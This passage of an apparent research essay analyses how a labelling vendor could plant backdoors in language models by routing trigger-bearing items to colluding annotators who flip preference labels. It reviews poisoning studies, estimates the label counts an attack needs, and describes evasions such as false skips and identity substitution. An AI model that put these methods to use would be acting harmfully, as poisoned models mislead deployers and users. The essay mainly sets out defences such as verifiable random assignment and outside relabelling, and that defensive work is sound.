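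A vendor would rarely have this access. Practising on a substitute model might not help either, since Pathmanathan and colleagues found almost no overlap between the best items for Llama 2 and those for the two other models they tested. And if the client writes the prompts, the vendor can only choose from items that already contain the trigger.

The evidence on how much selection helps is mixed. *RLHFPoison* (2023) found that carefully chosen false labels were much better than random ones at making a model write longer answers. Rando and Tramèr found that selecting only the most harmful conversations to poison had almost no benefit in attacks on reward models.

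### Poisoning the fine-tuning data as well

The number of routed items needed changes if the attacker can also poison the fine-tuning data. Sanderson and colleagues had 4,500 fine-tuning examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. They poisoned 0.5% of these, about 22 examples, along with 1% of the preference labels. The attack then succeeded close to 100% of the time under DPO. Poisoning only the fine-tuning examples had almost no effect, because later training on clean preference data suppressed the backdoor. Under PPO, the attack worked only when both datasets were poisoned.

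A vendor may sell the client example answers as well as preference labels. If one person writes each example, the attacker doesn't need to win a majority vote at that stage.

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) also poisoned both stages. Their triggers were angry sentences attached to violent requests, and they wanted the backdoor to respond to anger in general. They poisoned 1% of the preference data using 100 different sentences. After DPO, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 69% of prompts with those sentences and to 72% of prompts with angry sentences it had not seen. When they poisoned 10% of the data using 2,000 sentences, both figures were about 86%. Under PPO, poisoning 1% of the data gave success rates of 60% on Gemma-2B and 63% on Llama-3.2-3B.

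Those PPO results are much worse for the client than Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold would suggest. The reason is unclear. The two papers measure success differently, and the models in *GREAT* already gave harmful answers to between 12% and 28% of normal inputs. The main comparison also has no model trained on clean data, so some of the harmful answers to triggered prompts may not come from the poisoning.

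Dutta and colleagues write that earlier attacks needed as little as 1–5% of the data. That range doesn't separate reward models from language models, which is the most important distinction here. Rando and Tramèr needed 0.5% to corrupt a reward model and 5% to corrupt a language model.

### Some models barely respond

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 models with DPO, poisoning only the preference data. In one test they rewrote the preferred answer in 3% of pairs to mention a particular brand or political subject. With the trigger present, the rate of such mentions rose by 82 percentage points on Qwen-1.5-14B, averaged over four subjects, and by less than one point on Yi-1.5-9B. Larger models were not consistently safer. An annotator who only chooses between two answers could not make these edits. A second test, which swapped the labels on 5% of pairs, is closer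 to what routed colluders do. In that test, the trigger lowered helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points but honesty scores by at most 12.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5% and concluded that even a minimal amount can have a substantial effect. Their fitted curves don't support this very well. Assuming natural logarithms, the curve for one brand on Qwen-1.5-14B shows 0.5% poisoning roughly doubling a mention rate that starts below 0.1%. At 3% poisoning, the curve gives a mention rate of about 6%, but they measured 65% in the main experiment, so I would not use the curve to argue for or against their conclusion.

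A model can also learn to prefer the worse of two given answers without often writing such answers itself. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the training pairs favoured answers hostile to AI. After DPO, a Pythia model and a Qwen model each preferred the attacker's answer on at least 98% of these poisoned pairs, but on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time on Pythia and 7% on Qwen.

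| Study | Model | Poisoned preference data | Training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors* | LLaMA-2 7B | 0.5% | Reward model only | Harmful answer scores higher on 57.5% of triggered pairs |
| *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors* | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | 5% | Fine-tuning data also poisoned, then PPO | Backdoor emerges; no success rate |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | 5% | PPO | No meaningful success |
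| Sanderson and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | 2% | DPO | 100% success |
| Dutta and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | Fine-tuning data also poisoned, then DPO | 69% success |
| Dutta and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 1% | Fine-tuning data also poisoned, then PPO | 60% success |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models | 3%, with rewritten answers | DPO | Mentions rise by 1 to 82 points |
| *BenchDoor Attacks* | Pythia and Qwen | 10% | DPO | 30% and 7% success |

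### Share or number

The 0.5% in the worked example is 50 items, while Rando and Tramèr's 0.5% was 212. The worked example therefore has only about a quarter as many poisoned items as their smallest test, which matters if the number of poisoned items is more important than their share.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as the models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and the datasets grew with them. They report the same pattern for fine-tuning. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted backdoors with 200 poisoned prompts in training sets of 8,000 to 13,000. Their method rewards answers that a program can check, so it uses no human labels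 and a vendor would have no items to send to annotators.

Neither study tested preference labels. Rando and Tramèr thought that the share of poisoned items mattered more than the number, because two passes over data with 3% poisoning had less effect than one pass with 5%. This is weak evidence, because showing a model the same items twice is not the same as giving it twice as many items.

If a model needs 212 poisoned items to learn a trigger, the vendor would have to poison 2.1% of a 10,000-item dataset. If that number stays constant as datasets grow, larger clients would be more exposed, because 212 items is only about 0.02% of a million.

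### What each share costs in labels

Filling all three places on every triggered item takes three colluding labels per item. The five colluders have 1,500 labels between them.

| Poisoned share | Triggered items | Colluding labels | Share of five colluders' work | Colluders needed to keep it at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 150 | 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 100 | 300 | 20% | 10 |
| 2% | 200 | 600 | 40% | 20 |
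| 3% | 300 | 900 | 60% | 30 |
| 5% | 500 | 1,500 | 100% | 50 |

These percentages stay the same if the client buys more labels per item, and they fall by a third if the colluders cast only two of the three votes on each routed item.

The attack is still feasible at 2%, the share that worked under DPO. Each colluder would use 120 of 300 labels on triggered items, leaving 180 for honest work. Spreading the triggered items over 20 colluders would look more natural, but recruiting that many would be risky. If 28% of people agreed, as in the typing experiment by Lasecki and colleagues, the attacker would have to approach about 71 of the 100 annotators.

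At 5%, the five colluders would label only triggered items. A simple agreement score would rank them at the top, but they would have no ordinary work on which to earn a good record. A client that checked which annotators shared items would also see that these five shared none with the other 95. Even 5% might not be enough to plant the backdoor if the client uses PPO and keeps its fine-tuning data clean.

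### Why the labels have to be consistent

Targeted routing also makes the false labels consistent. All 50 triggered items have the false label, so nothing in the dataset contradicts the rule. Under random assignment, about 94% of them would have the true label, and the model would learn the opposite rule from them.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a fraction q of triggered items carry the false label, and treat those items as otherwise alike. The reward model fits them best when it gives the bad answer a probability q of winning, which means that the bad answer leads by

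ln(q / (1 − q))

points. On ordinary items, where honest mistakes make 2.8% of consensus labels wrong, the good answer leads by 3.5 points. On triggered items under random assignment, q is 5.6% and the good answer still leads by 2.8. The colluders have narrowed the gap slightly without reversing it. When q reaches 1, the formula has no finite value, and training keeps widening the bad answer's lead for as long as it runs.

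This constrains the vendor when the client writes the prompts. If a feature occurs in 100 items and the colluders fill only 50, honest annotators label the other half, so q is about 51% and the reward model learns no preference about the feature. The colluders therefore have to cover nearly all the items with the feature, and the more common it is, the more items they have to label. A feature found in 5% of items would take up all of the five colluders' work.

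None of these experiments varies consistency directly. Rando and Tramèr, like Sanderson and colleagues, reversed the label whenever the trigger appeared, which is the result that perfect routing would produce. The indirect evidence does point the expected way:

- Pathmanathan and colleagues found that false labels without any trigger had to make up 25% to 50% of the data. With no feature to set them apart, they compete with all the true labels.
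- In *PoisonBench*, a common word that many clean prompts probably also contain was a poor trigger, raising mentions of a brand by 7 points on Llama-3-8B. A rare word raised them by 97.
- Dutta and colleagues found that using too many different triggers weakened the backdoor. This spreads the lesson thinly but does not contradict it, so it is only a rough substitute for a test of consistency.

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) presents a backdoor attack on image classifiers that changes only labels, so the training images never contain the trigger. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced it by changing 1,500 of 50,000 labels. When they added the trigger at test time, the classifier put 99.7% of images from one class into the attacker's chosen class. A second trigger worked only 32% of the time, compared with the published 99.9%. If a similar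 attack worked on preference data, a client could not find the poisoned items by looking for a shared feature. But the attacker has to train models on the same images to work out which labels to change, and a vendor would need comparable access to the client's data and methods.

### No experiment has included the vote

All the preference experiments alter finished labels. Rando and Tramèr assumed one annotator per item and no quality checks, so their attacker didn't have to outvote other annotators. Defences also tend to start from finished labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) has the client assume a maximum number of false labels, K, and drop the K pairs whose reversal could affect training most. The method doesn't use information about who voted or try to identify the poisoned pairs. With K = 50, it would remove the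 50 triggered items only if they were the most influential ones.

A brief search found no experiment that passes poisoned preference labels through redundant voting before training a model. This gap may not matter much if routing succeeds completely, because three matching false votes produce the same finished label as a direct edit. But voting would also change the rest of the dataset. Rando and Tramèr suspect that preference training resists poison because it already has to tolerate a lot of disagreement between annotators. Voting removes much of that disagreement, and a unanimity filter removes more, so a model might learn from 50 consistent false labels more easily than it did from the same share of false labels in their data.

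A vendor also has different powers from the attackers in these experiments. *BadJudge* (2025), a study of backdoors in models that grade other models, describes a malicious annotator who controls the inputs and labels but not which subset of the data is poisoned. A vendor that labels the client's own prompts controls the labels and the subset but not the inputs, so it can't insert a trigger of its choosing, as the researchers did in most of these experiments. A fair test would use a feature that occurs naturally in the prompts as the trigger, collect three votes per item under both targeted routing and random assignment, and train a model on each set of consensus labels.

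## Checking and controlling the assignment

A client cannot use votes and label statistics to detect items that the vendor routed to colluding annotators. It can instead examine the assignment record, buy new labels from people the vendor doesn't control, or assign the items itself.

### Clusters in the assignment record

Suppose the client suspects a phrase and finds the 50 items that contain it. Under random assignment, each annotator has a 3% chance of labelling any given item, so the probability of missing all 50 is 0.97^50 = 0.22. About 78 of the 100 annotators would therefore label at least one of the items, with a standard deviation of about three. Under targeted routing, only five annotators would label any of them.

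The gap between a rigged assignment and a fair draw remains large even if the vendor gives one of the three places on each item to a randomly chosen honest annotator. The 50 items would then reach about 44 people, and each colluder would label 20 of the items. In a fair draw, the busiest annotator would label about five.

A client with no phrase in mind can run the same test on every phrase in the dataset. Running so many tests adds little risk of a false alarm, because a fair draw is extremely unlikely to look like this attack. Even for a phrase found in only five items, the chance that a fair draw would assign all 15 labels to some group of five annotators is less than one in ten trillion. The search can still miss a trigger that isn't a phrase, such as the angry tone in the experiments by Dutta and colleagues, unless the client thinks to look for it.

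The bigger problem is that honest vendors don't assign items at random either. If 50 prompts about one product arrive in the same delivery and only 12 annotators are working that morning, those 12 will label them all. Specialist queues have the same effect. To allow for this, the client could list who was qualified and on shift when each item went out, then redraw the assignments at random from those lists a few thousand times and count how often the items reach as few people as they actually did.

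But the vendor supplies the lists, and a dishonest vendor could report that only the colluders were on shift. The test is more likely to catch an employee who can change the queue but not the staff records.

### Counting how often annotators meet

The client can also count how many items each pair of annotators shared, without looking at the content. Honest pairs share about six on average, while each of the ten colluding pairs shares about 20 if the vendor spreads the triggered items evenly. There are so many honest pairs that the highest count among them would reach 16 or 17 by chance. On average, fewer than one honest pair would share 18 or more items, compared with about nine of the ten colluding pairs, all drawn from the same five people.

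Counting trios works even better. Five people form only ten trios, so if they label 50 items, each trio shares an average of five. In a fair draw, the chance that any trio in the job would share five items is about one in 800.

Both counts quickly become less useful as the number of colluders grows. Ten colluders form 45 pairs, and each pair would share about nine items, as roughly one in six honest pairs does. They also form 120 trios, so no trio would need to label more than one triggered item together. Searching by phrase remains more useful, because only ten people would label the 50 items, instead of 78.

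The pair count also fails if the vendor needs only two votes out of three. That takes 50 colluding pairings instead of 150, and five colluders can fit those within normal overlap, as the comparison with ByzShield showed. A unanimity filter forces the vendor to fill all three places with colluders, which makes the routing easier to see in the record.

Peer review offers some evidence on how hard this kind of search is when honest people cluster too. Some computer science conferences have found collusion rings, in which researchers arrange to review one another's papers, often through bidding (telling the conference which papers they would like to review). In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) planted simulated rings in two sets of bidding data and ran algorithms that look for unusually dense groups.

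When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best algorithm's list of suspects overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average. Overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either, so a list of ten suspects with five correct would score 33%. Colluders who escaped every algorithm got to review up to 30% of the other members' papers in one dataset and 24% in the other.

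Bids reflect research interests, so honest reviewers also form dense groups. A labelling client would have much cleaner data to search if its vendor assigned items at random. Records from a vendor that routes items by skill would look more like the bids. Jecmen and colleagues warn that false positives could damage honest people's reputations, and they suggest bringing in other kinds of data. For a labelling client, the most useful addition is a second opinion on the labels.

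### Fresh labels from outside the vendor

If only colluders have labelled an item, their collusion on it is impossible to detect without a ground-truth label. *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) claims this of collusion in general, which is too strong. The paper proposes a system that learns when to pay for a costly but accurate label instead of inferring the answer from cheap ones. A client could get accurate labels from its own staff or a second vendor.

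The simplest plan is to relabel a random sample. The table assumes one outside label per item, from annotators with an accuracy of 0.9.

| Items relabelled | Chance of missing all 50 triggered items | Triggered items in the sample, on average | Disagreements from ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 60% | 0.5 | 12 |
| 500 (5%) | 8% | 2.5 | 61 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 0.5% | 5 | 122 |

The client can sample a triggered item without noticing it, because the outside annotators disagree with about 12% of honest consensus labels, mostly through their own mistakes. In the 5% sample, the triggered items add about two disagreements to the 61 that the client should expect anyway. Buying three outside labels per item and taking a majority reduces the ordinary disagreements to about 27, but the client then pays for 1,500 labels and still has only two or three poisoned items among about 30 disputed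 ones.

Relabelling is much more informative when the client knows which items to suspect. Suppose the record shows that the same few people labelled every item containing a certain phrase, and an outside annotator relabels ten of those items. About one of the ten new labels will disagree with the old one if the vendor had an innocent reason for the routing, compared with about nine if colluders supplied the old labels.

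Ten labels can therefore help distinguish a specialist team from a colluding one, which the record alone can't do. They would also expose a vendor that picks annotators for the opinions they honestly hold. For medical prompts, though, the ten labels have to come from doctors the vendor did not supply.

The client should choose which items to relabel after the labels arrive. If the vendor knew the choice in advance, it could avoid sending those items to colluding annotators.

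A client could also have a second vendor supply one of the three labels on every item, which would keep the total at 30,000 labels. Two colluders at the first vendor would still win a majority vote, but a unanimity filter would let through only about five of the 50 false labels. If the second vendor supplied two of the three labels, a majority vote would let through nine or ten. These figures assume that the two vendors don't share annotators. The client would have to check this, since a freelancer can work for both.

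### Known-answer items and the trigger

Clients and vendors often mix items whose answers they already know into the labelling work. The 2018 survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* describes one method that uses these items to detect colluders, and another that estimates the probability of collusion from workers' past collaboration on the same tasks. Colluders who give false labels only to items that contain the trigger will pass the first check unless the known-answer items also contain it.

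Suppose the client secretly adds 200 known-answer items, chosen at random from material like the rest. On average one will contain the trigger, and there is a 37% chance that none will. If one does, the vendor sends it to colluders and the consensus label is wrong. But honest mistakes would already produce five or six wrong consensus labels among the 200, so one more would not stand out.

A client that suspects a phrase can write several known-answer items around it. If it writes three, honest mistakes would make all three consensus labels wrong only about twice in 100,000 times. Covering 1,000 possible phrases would take 3,000 extra items and 9,000 extra labels, adding 30% to the bill, and the right phrase would still have to be among them.

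The client also has to set the answers to the test items itself. If the vendor helps, as Scale AI did for OpenAI, it knows which items are tests. Even if the client writes the items, a preference question with an indisputable answer may look unusually easy, so a vendor might learn to recognise these questions and send them to honest annotators.

### Letting the client draw the assignment

If the client draws three annotators at random for each item, the five colluders will rarely form a majority, and the client doesn't need to know anything about the trigger. The draw can be done in a way that both sides can verify.

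1. Before it sees any items, the vendor gives the client a final list of annotators with a stable identifier and qualifications for each.
2. The client fixes the list of items.
3. The two sides obtain a random number that neither of them could have chosen.
4. A program that both sides have agreed on turns the number and the two lists into an assignment table.
5. When the labels arrive, the client compares the record with the table.

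The client can generate the random number itself if nobody else needs to trust the draw. If the vendor or an auditor also wants proof that nobody rigged it, the two sides can use a committed draw. Each side secretly picks a long random number and sends the other a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the number but won't match if somebody changes it. After exchanging hashes, they reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to a number before seeing the other's.

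A side that dislikes the result can still refuse to reveal its number. To avoid this, the two sides could agree to use a value that a public randomness service will publish at a set time, after both lists are final. Anyone with the lists can then rerun the program and check the table.

If the vendor writes the prompts, it has to hand them over before the draw that assigns items to annotators. Otherwise an accomplice could write the trigger only into items already assigned to colluders.

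The vendor could also exploit the need to replace annotators who fall ill, skip items or miss deadlines. A fair draw gives honest annotators about 143 of the 150 places on triggered items. The vendor could record those 143 as skipped and give them to colluders, and the false skips would affect only about 0.5% of the job's labels. To prevent this, the program can put all 100 annotators in a random order for each item and pass a skipped item to the next person. The vendor would then have to falsely record an average of nearly 50 skips per item to fill all three places with colluders.

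### What randomisation has cost in peer review

A client may worry that a random draw will send items to people who label them poorly. Conferences have the same problem when they match papers to reviewers, and some have measured how much randomness worsens the match. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that lets organisers cap the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper. The algorithm finds the probabilities that give the best expected match within the cap, then draws an assignment from them.

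A test of this method used reconstructed data from ICLR 2018, an AI conference, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. Each pairing had a score for how similar the paper was to the reviewer's past work. Capping the chance of every pairing at 50% kept 90.8% of the highest possible total similarity. In a simulation, the reviewer with the eighth-highest similarity to a paper could guarantee getting it by bidding strategically when there was no cap, but had at most a 50% chance with the cap.

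Similarity only predicts how good a match will be. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) examines how much reviewers said they knew about the papers they received. The data came from a workshop with 95 papers and the AAAI 2022 conference with 8,450, which had both used this kind of randomisation with caps of about 50%. Because the randomisation had produced many different pairings, the researchers could reweight the reviews to estimate what less random assignments would have achieved.

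Without randomisation, reviewers' self-rated expertise would have been about the same at the workshop and slightly higher at AAAI. These ratings don't directly measure the quality of the reviews, but randomisation seems to have done less harm than the 9% drop in similarity suggests.

However, a 50% cap would do little to protect a majority vote. It limits a single dishonest reviewer, but if the vendor could inflate five colluders' match scores on triggered items, each could have a 50% chance of being assigned to an item. They would then fill an average of 2.5 of its three places, and could have a majority on every triggered item. A labelling client needs a cap much closer to the 3% chance each annotator would have in a uniform draw, and the peer-review results don't show how much that would reduce match quality. The reduction should be small for ordinary items that most annotators can judge,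 and larger for specialist ones.

Jecmen and colleagues also found a way to keep associated reviewers off the same paper. They randomly divided the ICLR reviewers into groups of 15 and barred members of a group from sharing a paper, which did not reduce total similarity any further. A labelling client could likewise bar annotators who share a manager, an office or a recruiter from labelling the same item. If all the colluders worked under one manager, they could never form a majority on an item. But the client would have to get the list of teams from the vendor or ask the annotators.

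### Drawing within specialist pools

For items that need expertise, the client can draw annotators at random from the people who have it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a conference with two subject areas, one with three papers and three reviewers and the other with two of each. Every reviewer is equally suited to every paper in their own area and unsuited to the others, so a uniform draw within each area loses no match quality.

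The earlier capping method can miss this solution. With a 50% cap, it scores a draw that gives each paper in the larger area only two possible reviewers the same as one that makes all three equally likely. Xu and colleagues change the objective so that each further increase in a pairing's probability counts for less, which favours spreading assignments more widely.

Their results also show why a client should ask what a vendor means by "randomised". On the ICLR data, with match quality at 95% of the maximum, a paper's most likely reviewer still had an 87% chance, on average, of being assigned it. A vendor could truthfully call such a system randomised even though most of its assignments would be predictable.

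Even a uniform draw needs a large enough pool. With three labels per item and all five colluders in the pool, the pool must have about 77 members to keep the chance of a colluding majority below 1%. With 40 members, the chance is 3.6%. The client should therefore agree on the qualifications for each pool before the vendor sees the items, and add outside specialists to small pools. It should also check annotators' qualifications itself, so the vendor can't fill a pool with colluders.

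### When the attacker sees the assignment

A vendor that can't change the draw can still see it, and might try to bribe the people who received the triggered items. *Adversarial Task Allocation* (Hajaj and Vorobeychik, 2017) models a similar situation as a game in which a defender divides labelling tasks among workers of known accuracy, and an attacker then picks one worker to attack. The defender gets no value from that worker's tasks.

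Giving every task to the most accurate worker is best when there is no attacker, but the defender would lose everything if an attacker targeted that worker. For tasks of equal value, the best random policy gives each worker the defender uses a share inversely proportional to their accuracy. If two workers have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, the more accurate one gets 40% of the tasks and the other gets 60%. Each then contributes the same expected value (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), so the attacker gains nothing by targeting one over the other.

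In the experiments, a fixed assignment that the attacker could see worked almost as well for the defender as a random one that the attacker could not see. *Adversarial Task Assignment* (2018), by the same researchers, allows attacks on several workers. If the tasks are equally valuable, the defender should give each one to a single worker, because a second label on one task means leaving another undone. When tasks differ in value, assigning several workers to one task can be better, but finding the best assignment becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases efficiently.

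These results don't mean that a labelling client can do without a random draw. In both papers the defender controls the assignment, but under targeted routing the client has given up that control. The defender also cares about the total value of completed tasks. Losing 50 of 10,000 equally valuable items would reduce that total by only 0.5%, but those 50 items are all a backdoor attacker wants. The client can't give the items at risk a higher value because it doesn't know which they are.

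An attacker who acts after the assignment is still useful to consider. Suppose the vendor sees a fair draw and then tries to recruit two of the three annotators on each triggered item. It needs 100 annotator places on these items, and most annotators hold only one or two. Even if it started with those who held the most, it would have to recruit more than 30 people, compared with five when it controls the routing.

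### A different person behind the identifier

The draw decides which identifier receives an item, so a vendor can get around it more easily by having a colluder log in under someone else's identifier.

Academic conferences have already faced attempts to manipulate who reviews a paper. Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025) report in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* that staff at OpenReview, a platform that manages peer review, found 94 reviewer profiles with false identities. Dishonest researchers had signed up under other people's names and publication records, then tried to get assigned to their own papers to review them favourably. OpenReview had verified an email address for each profile by sending a link, and 92 of the 94 addresses belonged to reputable universities. In many cases the impostor had used a university's alias system to create an address resembling the victim's name.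 Shah and colleagues say that randomised assignment limits the chance of getting a colluding reviewer, but that conferences need stronger solutions.

A labelling vendor issues the accounts itself, so it would not have to deceive a platform as those impostors did. To control all 50 triggered items after a fair draw, it would have to let colluders give about 143 labels under honest annotators' identifiers. The record would match the table exactly, and about 78 people would appear to have labelled the 50 items. Identity substitution therefore defeats both inspection of the record and the random draw. Relabelling would still work, because it tests the label regardless of who gave it.

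A client can make substitution harder by running the labelling tool itself, so that the vendor can't edit annotators' answers before they arrive. The client would also see the device and network address behind each login, which Shah and colleagues recommend checking in peer review. If five people answered under dozens of identifiers, the same devices and addresses might keep recurring. This is only a partial remedy, because honest annotators in one office may share a network and careful colluders could use separate devices.

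The client could also ask annotators directly whether they gave particular labels. Checking a random 1% of the 30,000 labels would miss all 143 substitutions about 24% of the time, and checking 3% would miss them about 1% of the time. The client would have to use a channel that the vendor doesn't run and ask soon after the work, since people forget individual items.

### Choosing between the checks

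| Check | Extra cost in the worked example | What the client must know | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the assignment record | No extra labels | Who labelled each item, and ideally who was qualified and on shift | Honest clusters, larger conspiracies and false records |
| Relabelling a random 5% | 500 to 1,500 labels | Where to find competent annotators outside the vendor | An 8% chance of missing every triggered item, and too few disagreements to stand out |
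| Relabelling ten suspicious items | 10 labels | Which items look suspicious, and where to find outside annotators | Triggers that the client never suspects |
| Drawing the assignment | No extra labels, but the client must control the queue and verify identities | Who belongs to each pool, before the vendor sees the items | Small or captured pools, false replacements and impostors |

The random draw is the best choice for a client that can get it, because it prevents most of the damage without requiring the client to guess the trigger. It protects much less if the vendor still controls the accounts.

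If a client has to let the vendor assign items, the contract should at least require stable annotator identifiers. The client can then search the labelling records for phrases whose items went to unusually few annotators, and buy ten labels from outside the vendor for each phrase. Even if shift schedules and specialist queues cause 50 false alarms, checking them all would take 500 labels, the same number as relabelling a random 5% of the dataset once.
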